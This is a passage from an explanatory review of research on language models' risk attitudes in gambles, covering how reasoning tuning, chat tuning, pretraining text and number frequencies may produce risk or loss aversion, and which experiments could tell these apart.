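Ge and colleagues found that tuning models to reason removes human-like risk attitudes. They gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people, and compared the choices with those of a risk-neutral chooser, who always takes the option with the higher expected value. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, chose much as this chooser would. Their correlations with its choices were between 0.86 and 1 for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with less than 0.5 for conversational models from the same companies.

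Neither group was much like people. Among the leading commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with the human participants, at 0.42. The participants' correlation with the risk-neutral chooser was only 0.14, partly because Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

They attribute the difference between the groups to training in mathematical reasoning. Their evidence includes pairs of open models from the same family, such as Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and its mathematical counterpart. But both models in each pair had been tuned, so comparing them doesn't show how either differs from its base model.

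The Instruct version of OLMo 3 started from the fine-tuned Think version, which already chose very consistently. Fine-tuning on chat answers, before DPO began, sharply reduced this consistency for both gains and losses. The conversational examples seem to have undone part of what the reasoning examples had taught. A less rational pattern in a finished assistant need not be left over from pretraining, since later tuning can bring it back or create it.

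Wang and colleagues' results seem to contradict the link with mathematics. Their mathematical Qwen model scored 27.84 on the questionnaire, and the best utility function predicted only 73.68 per cent of its lottery choices. The Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was even less predictable, at 60.12 per cent. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a simple model of choice reproduced the decisions of reasoning models almost perfectly.

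The likely reason is that Wang and colleagues asked for a single letter and limited each answer to 50 tokens, which leaves a reasoning model little room to multiply prizes by probabilities. Ge and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens. The two teams may also have tested different versions of the mathematical Qwen model, since only the one Ge and colleagues used has "Instruct" in its name. Base models normally have to answer straight away, so it would be unfair to compare them with a reasoning model that has first written out the calculation.

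The way a gamble is presented also affects the models' choices. In part of their experiment, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. They call the resulting change in choices the description–history gap. When shown payoffs, all the leading commercial models moved away from expected value and towards the human choices, and the conversational models moved furthest. The same model could therefore look fairly rational or fairly human depending on the format.

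Even the choice of equation can change the apparent risk attitude. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory to the same human choices. The exponent of the value function was 0.87 in the first version, close to Tversky and Kahneman's 0.88, but 0.04 in the second, which would mean extreme risk aversion. Each gamble contained only gains or only losses, so the second version could not separate loss aversion from how consistently people chose, and its other parameters shifted to compensate.

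A similar caution applies to Buchanan and Foster's results. They found risk aversion in all twelve models they tested on a portfolio task, but the estimated preferences changed with the prompt in ways inconsistent with a stable attitude.

### What a risk-neutral or risk-loving base model would mean

A base model that chose a sure $500 over a 50% chance of $1,000 half the time would look risk-neutral. It might be comparing expected values, answering at random, or imitating a mix of cautious and bold writers. Raising the prize to $1,100 would help distinguish these explanations. A model comparing expected values would then choose the gamble almost every time, one answering at random would still choose it half the time, and one imitating a mix of writers would probably choose it somewhat more than half the time.

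Only the first result would count clearly against the pretraining explanation, because the model would understand the gamble and still lack the human attitude. If the result were the mixture, the model would have learned to imitate cautious writers from the pretraining text, and tuning would have made it answer like them more often. Both stages would then be needed to explain the assistant's caution.

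A consistent preference for gambles in a base model would be harder to dismiss as random answering, since random answers have no consistent direction. It would suggest that pretraining had produced a risk attitude, which would be human-like for losses or small chances of a large gain, but not for ordinary gains. No true base model discussed here has shown a general preference for risk. The two that Wang and colleagues tested leaned slightly towards caution, if anything.

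Neither result would show that preference labels cause a later change towards caution, because the instruction data could still be the cause, as the Mistral experiment suggests.

The checkpoints needed to separate the two already exist, since *The One-Word Census* includes OLMo 3 and another open model, Tülu 3, at all four stages. Testing them on simple gambles, with the options in both orders and the probabilities recorded, would take little compute. OLMo 3 would still be a poor test of the effect of human raters, because its preference pairs came mostly from other models.

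## What in the training text could produce risk attitudes

If tests on those checkpoints showed that a base model was already cautious, we still wouldn't know why. Pretraining data contains trillions of tokens on a wide range of subjects, and it could produce a risk attitude in at least three ways.

The simplest way a model could acquire risk attitudes is by copying them. People write about the choices they made and the ones they recommend, and a model trained to predict that text will often predict the cautious option. A model could also learn associations between words. If "gamble" often appears near "lost" and "ruined", and "guaranteed" near "safe", the model may favour the guaranteed option even in a choice unlike any in its training text. Finally, it could learn how often different amounts and probabilities occur. If small sums are much more common than large ones, the model may distinguish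 $10 from $20 more sharply than $1,010 from $1,020, and anyone who valued money that way would be cautious about gambles.

A model could copy risk attitudes only from training text that describes choices, but it could learn word associations from any writing about danger and loss, and number frequencies from price lists. Testing the model on gambles written in bare symbols, without words such as "win" and "lose", would help distinguish the effects of words and numbers. A risk attitude based on number frequencies should weaken less in that test than one based on words.

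### Copying choices and advice

Models could copy risk attitudes from everyday language as well as from memorised psychology problems. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) mentions two proverbs. "A bird in the hand is worth two in the bush" recommends caution with gains, and "desperate times call for desperate measures" recommends risk when things are going badly.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) found in *Mimicry Without Understanding* that models readily copy preferences described in a prompt. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B Instruct that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value but that people preferred, for example, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery, which paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances, and a sure amount in one currency. The models took the sure amount more often when it was in the currency that people preferred, although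 this effect weakened when taking it meant giving up half the expected value.

The models copied people's preference for Tenits even when the report gave them no reason to. In a second version, people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, as anyone would if the currencies were equally good, but the models still favoured Tenits.

Yechiam and Tarabeih also showed the models abstracts of three reviews of loss aversion, which put the loss multiplier at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The models then accepted or rejected coin tosses that could win $6 or lose various amounts. The more loss aversion the abstract reported, the more loss-averse the models' answers were, although the research describes loss aversion as a bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about biases could become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models.

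That is possible, but this experiment only weakly supports it. The prompt told the models to answer "using *only* the information provided below", so they may have just been following that instruction. Both models had also been tuned, and the abstracts were in the prompt, not in the training data. Copying from a prompt also seems to depend on how the preference is presented. The smaller models that Wang and colleagues tested, two of them base models, did not pick up a person's attitude from 40 examples of their choices.

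### Words associated with harm

Psychologists have studied the second route with word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that a program calculates from the words that appear near a given word in a large collection of text. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "asbestos" will probably be closer to "poison" than to "pillow".

In *Predicting Risk Perception*, Bhatia (2019) used such vectors to predict how risky people think things are. He fitted a model that turned the vectors into participants' risk ratings, and it predicted the ratings of risks left out of the fitting. A model fitted to ratings for smoking, skydiving and vacuum cleaners, for instance, could estimate a rating for asbestos. The way people write about a danger evidently carries information about how dangerous they think it is. A language model learns from the same patterns in far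 more text, so it very likely acquires this information too.

Judging how dangerous something is differs greatly from choosing between gambles. Someone can think skydiving is dangerous and still enjoy it, and a lottery ticket is risky without being dangerous. Bhatia also needed human ratings to turn the vectors into predictions, so his results show that the text contains information about perceived risk, but not that a model would act on it.

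There is some evidence that word associations from pretraining can survive a lot of preference tuning. Christian and colleagues compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma, including one design that keeps more of the original language model intact. The two families still scored words about achievement and words about love differently after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Nobody seems to have repeated this with words such as "gamble" and "guaranteed".

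### Framing in war, business and sport

If a model's risk attitudes depend on wording, the same odds should produce different choices in different stories. Payne tested this with GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. All of these models had been tuned, so the results can't show what came from pretraining.

Each scenario offered half a point for certain, a 50 per cent chance of one point or a 25 per cent chance of two points. The expected value was always half a point. Payne wrote one version about an opportunity and one about a threat, and scored the choices 0, 1 or 2 from safest to riskiest. The framing effect is the average score in the threat version minus the average in the opportunity version, so a positive number matches the human pattern. The table shows the published effects, with averages calculated from them:

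| Scenario | Range over the five models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Sports final | 1.40 to 1.84 | 1.67 |
| Border dispute | 0.24 to 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Naval crisis | 0.23 to 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Border dispute, in French | −0.16 to 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Business merger | −0.24 to 0.12 | −0.03 |
| Blocked trade route | −0.36 to 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Career change | −0.60 to −0.37 | −0.51 |

The table doesn't support the general claim in Payne's abstract that military scenarios produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones. By far the largest effect is in the sports final, a civilian scenario, and the three civilian scenarios average 0.38, compared with 0.22 for the four geopolitical ones. The effects in the military scenarios were more consistent, however, since every model moved in the human direction in both the naval crisis and the English border dispute.

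The two versions of the sports scenario differ in more than their wording, so the result is probably not a framing effect. In the opportunity version, the game is tied with two minutes left, so a certain half point gives the team the lead. In the threat version, the team is 15 points behind, so half a point is useless. A sensible coach would play safe in the first case and gamble in the second, and GPT-4o gave roughly this reason for its choice.

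Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the choice in mathematical notation. The framing effect vanished, and 396 of 400 answers stated indifference between the options. When the models had to pick, they chose the certain option every time. This version resembles the bare-symbols test, but it may not show that framing comes from the words, because o3's published answers refer to a linear value function, apparently given in the problem, which makes the chooser risk-neutral by definition. The certain option was also labelled as the first of the three, and the models may have chosen it only for that reason.

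*The Long Road to the Same Answer* reports the opposite of the human framing effect in seven models, with an average score of −0.34. All seven also showed the opposite of human loss aversion, although the five test questions differed too much for a firm conclusion. If tuned models learned the framing effect from ordinary language, as Payne argues, they don't show it in every set of questions.

### Valuing an amount by its rank

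The third route comes from a theory about people. Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006), in *Decision by sampling*, propose that we have no internal scale for the value of money. When we consider an amount, we recall a few others and count how many of them are smaller. The amount's value is its relative rank:

r = (R − 1) / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of amounts in the comparison, including the one we are judging, and R is the rank of the amount we are judging, counting from the smallest. The result runs from 0 for the smallest amount to 1 for the largest.

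Suppose a person remembers ten gains: £1, £2, £4, £8, £15, £30, £60, £120, £250 and £600. Small amounts are common and large ones are rare. New amounts then get these values:

| New gain | Remembered gains that are smaller | Value |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | 4 | 0.4 |
| £20 | 5 | 0.5 |
| £100 | 7 | 0.7 |
| £200 | 8 | 0.8 |

Going from £10 to £20 adds as much value as going from £100 to £200, although the second step is ten times as large. A sure £100 has a value of 0.7 and a sure £200 has a value of 0.8. If the person multiplies value by probability, an even chance of £200 has a value of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, well below that of the sure £100. This person is risk-averse only because large sums are rare in memory.

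Loss aversion follows if small losses are even more common than small gains. This is plausible, since most people receive their salary in one lump and spend it in many small payments. Suppose the remembered losses are £1, £2, £3, £5, £8, £12, £20, £40, £80 and £300. A loss of £50 is larger than eight of them, so it ranks at 0.8. A gain of £50 is larger than only six of the remembered gains, so it ranks at 0.6. The person would refuse an even bet to win or lose £50, and would risk losing £50 only if the possible win were more than £120.

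Stewart and colleagues checked the idea against a year of payments into and out of accounts at a British bank. The frequency of an amount x was roughly proportional to x^−0.93 for money coming in and x^−0.96 for money going out. Frequency falls faster with size for money going out, so small losses are relatively more common than small gains, as the theory requires.

But the difference is very small. If amounts followed these two formulas exactly between £1 and £10,000, a gain of £100 would rank at 0.42 and a loss of £100 at 0.45. The loss would count for only 8 per cent more, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's students gave losses more than twice the weight. The formula for gains also predicts far too much caution, because an even chance of £1,000 would be worth 0.34, less than the 0.42 for a sure £100. The theory gets the shape of the curves right, but these bank payments don't produce effects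 of a realistic size.

It does better with probabilities, for which the data came from text. Stewart and colleagues asked 40 people to translate 71 phrases, such as "highly unlikely", into numbers. They then counted the phrases in the British National Corpus, which contains about 100 million words of written and spoken English. Phrases for very low and very high probabilities were much more common than those in the middle. The researchers estimated that "never" expressed a probability about 38,600 times, while "fifty-fifty chance" did so nine times.

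An increase from 0 to 5 per cent therefore passes many more remembered probabilities than an increase from 45 to 50 per cent. When Stewart and colleagues fitted Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula to these ranks, the parameter was 0.59, almost the same as the 0.61 that Tversky and Kahneman had estimated from choices about gains. This gives some support to the pretraining explanation, because a language model's training text contains the same phrases in similar proportions.

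### A failed prediction in people

Decision by sampling also predicts that people's choices will change after they see a different set of amounts. Forsgren, Frimanson and Juslin tested this in *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model*. Participants first made 60 choices involving either mostly low or mostly high sums, and then everyone made the same six choices. The theory predicts that a moderately large prize will rank higher after mostly low sums, so the riskier option should look better because it offered the larger prize.

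The size of the earlier sums made almost no difference to participants' choices. The 728 participants in the analysis chose the riskier option 45 per cent of the time after low sums and 44 per cent after high ones. The data were about 12 times as likely if the earlier sums had no effect as if they had one.

The story around the choice mattered much more. Some participants chose between gambles, and others between online jobs with the same payments and chances of getting paid. Among people with little experience of such jobs, about 60 per cent of choices were risky in the job version and under 30 per cent in the gamble version. This suggests that, at least for people, words and context influence risk attitudes more than recently seen numbers do.

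Forsgren and colleagues acknowledge that people might still compare amounts with a lifetime of memories, which a ten-minute experiment would hardly change. Their result also doesn't rule out the third route for language models, because a network could develop curved responses to numbers from how often those numbers appear in text, even if people don't.

### A network trained only on arithmetic

In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) tested whether the numbers in training text could produce risk attitudes without the language. They trained a network with about 10 million parameters, starting from random values, on one million equations such as "0.5*100=+50", the kind of calculation needed to find a gamble's expected value. The training data contained no sentences, human choices or preference labels.

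The data came in four versions. In the "uniform" version, every probability from 0 to 1 and every amount from 0 to 300 was equally likely. The "ecological" version imitated the real world, with most probabilities near 0 or 1 and many more small amounts than large ones. The other two versions used the same distributions but scrambled the answers, for example by giving them random plus or minus signs.

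The networks did not choose between gambles. Zhu and colleagues wrote each gamble as an equation, recorded the activations in the network's final layer, and fitted a regression that predicted from them how often people chose each option. This resembles what Binz and Schulz did with LLaMA. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices each regression explained in the 13,000-gamble dataset, using gambles left out of the fitting:

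| Source of the activations | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Trained on realistic numbers | 57.7% |
| Trained on uniform numbers | 56.4% |
| Realistic numbers, scrambled answers | 38.5% |
| Uniform numbers, scrambled answers | 38.5% |
| Untrained network | 33.1% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct, reading the gambles in words | 54.0% |

The arithmetic network came fairly close to the 62.3 per cent reached by a network trained directly on people's choices, and did slightly better than a tuned Llama model with 7,000 times as many parameters. This confirms a suspicion about fitted models such as Centaur, that a network can predict well after fitting even if it learned nothing from human writing beforehand.

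The experiment isolates the effect of the training data unusually well, because the trained networks differed in nothing else. Realistic numbers improved the score by only 1.3 percentage points, whereas correct answers improved it by 18 or 19, so the network was useful for predicting people mainly because it had learned arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues also tried nine combinations of distributions for probabilities and amounts, and all nine scored between 55.5 and 57.7 per cent.

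Another analysis gives more support to the idea that the numbers in training text could produce risk attitudes. Zhu and colleagues arranged the network's internal representations of the numbers from −300 to 300 along a single line, a step that uses no data on human choices. In the network trained on realistic numbers, large amounts lay closer together than small ones, and losses were spaced more widely than gains. The best-fitting prospect-theory curve had a loss multiplier of 1.4. The curves for the networks trained on other data and for the Llama model were less human-like.

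The loss multiplier may come from the way minus signs appear in the equations. Decision by sampling attributes loss aversion to small losses being more common, but that can't explain the multiplier because Zhu and colleagues drew gains and losses from the same distribution.

The spacing of numbers inside a network isn't a preference. The network trained on realistic numbers gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.98 on new equations of the same kind. If it always chose the option with the larger answer, it would be almost perfectly risk-neutral. The human-like choices appeared only after the regression was fitted to people's choices.

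Zhu and colleagues conclude that biases in language models may come from training on numbers, even without natural language. Their results show this is possible, but a language model would also have to use its curved representation of numbers when making choices, which they did not test.

### Checkpoints and missing texts

The most direct evidence would come from watching a risk attitude develop during pretraining, tracing it to particular documents, or retraining without the suspected texts. Nobody seems to have published any of these experiments. Itzhak and colleagues varied the instruction data and the random seeds, but not the pretraining text.

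*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compares successive OpenAI products and reports that newer ones gamble more and have little or no loss aversion. These products differ in size, data and tuning, so we can't infer from the trend how risk attitudes change as a single model is trained on more text.

The materials needed to study how risk attitudes develop during pretraining are public. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracks other abilities across about 20 pretraining checkpoints from each of several models, including OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Pythia. It also covers two 7-billion-parameter models from the LLM360 project, Amber and Crystal. Amber was trained mostly on ordinary language, while Crystal's training data leaned towards code. If risk attitudes come from copying people's choices and advice, they should be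 stronger in Amber, provided both models understand the gambles equally well.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) offers a good design for testing the effect of removing texts, although it concerns toxic language, not risk. The researchers trained small models on a small text collection in which 3.39 per cent of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences reduced the models' bias significantly. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance equally but reduced bias less, so the effect on bias depended on the content of the removed text and not just the amount.

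A similar experiment on risk could test for copying by removing financial advice, gambling stories and psychology papers. To test whether risk attitudes come from the amounts of money in the text, researchers could keep every word and replace those amounts with evenly distributed ones. Word associations would be harder to isolate, because removing a word like "lose" from the text would damage much else. Having another model rewrite the suspect passages is a risky shortcut. In the toxicity experiment, this reduced bias surprisingly little, and the researchers suspect that the rewriting model introduced its own biases.

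Influence functions, which estimate how much each training text changed a particular prediction, could in principle trace a risk attitude to specific documents. The estimates need to be checked by retraining, which takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies the method to grammar, reports about 5,700 hours of GPU time for this step. Small models would need less, but, like the smaller versions of GPT-3, they may not handle gambles well enough to show a risk attitude.
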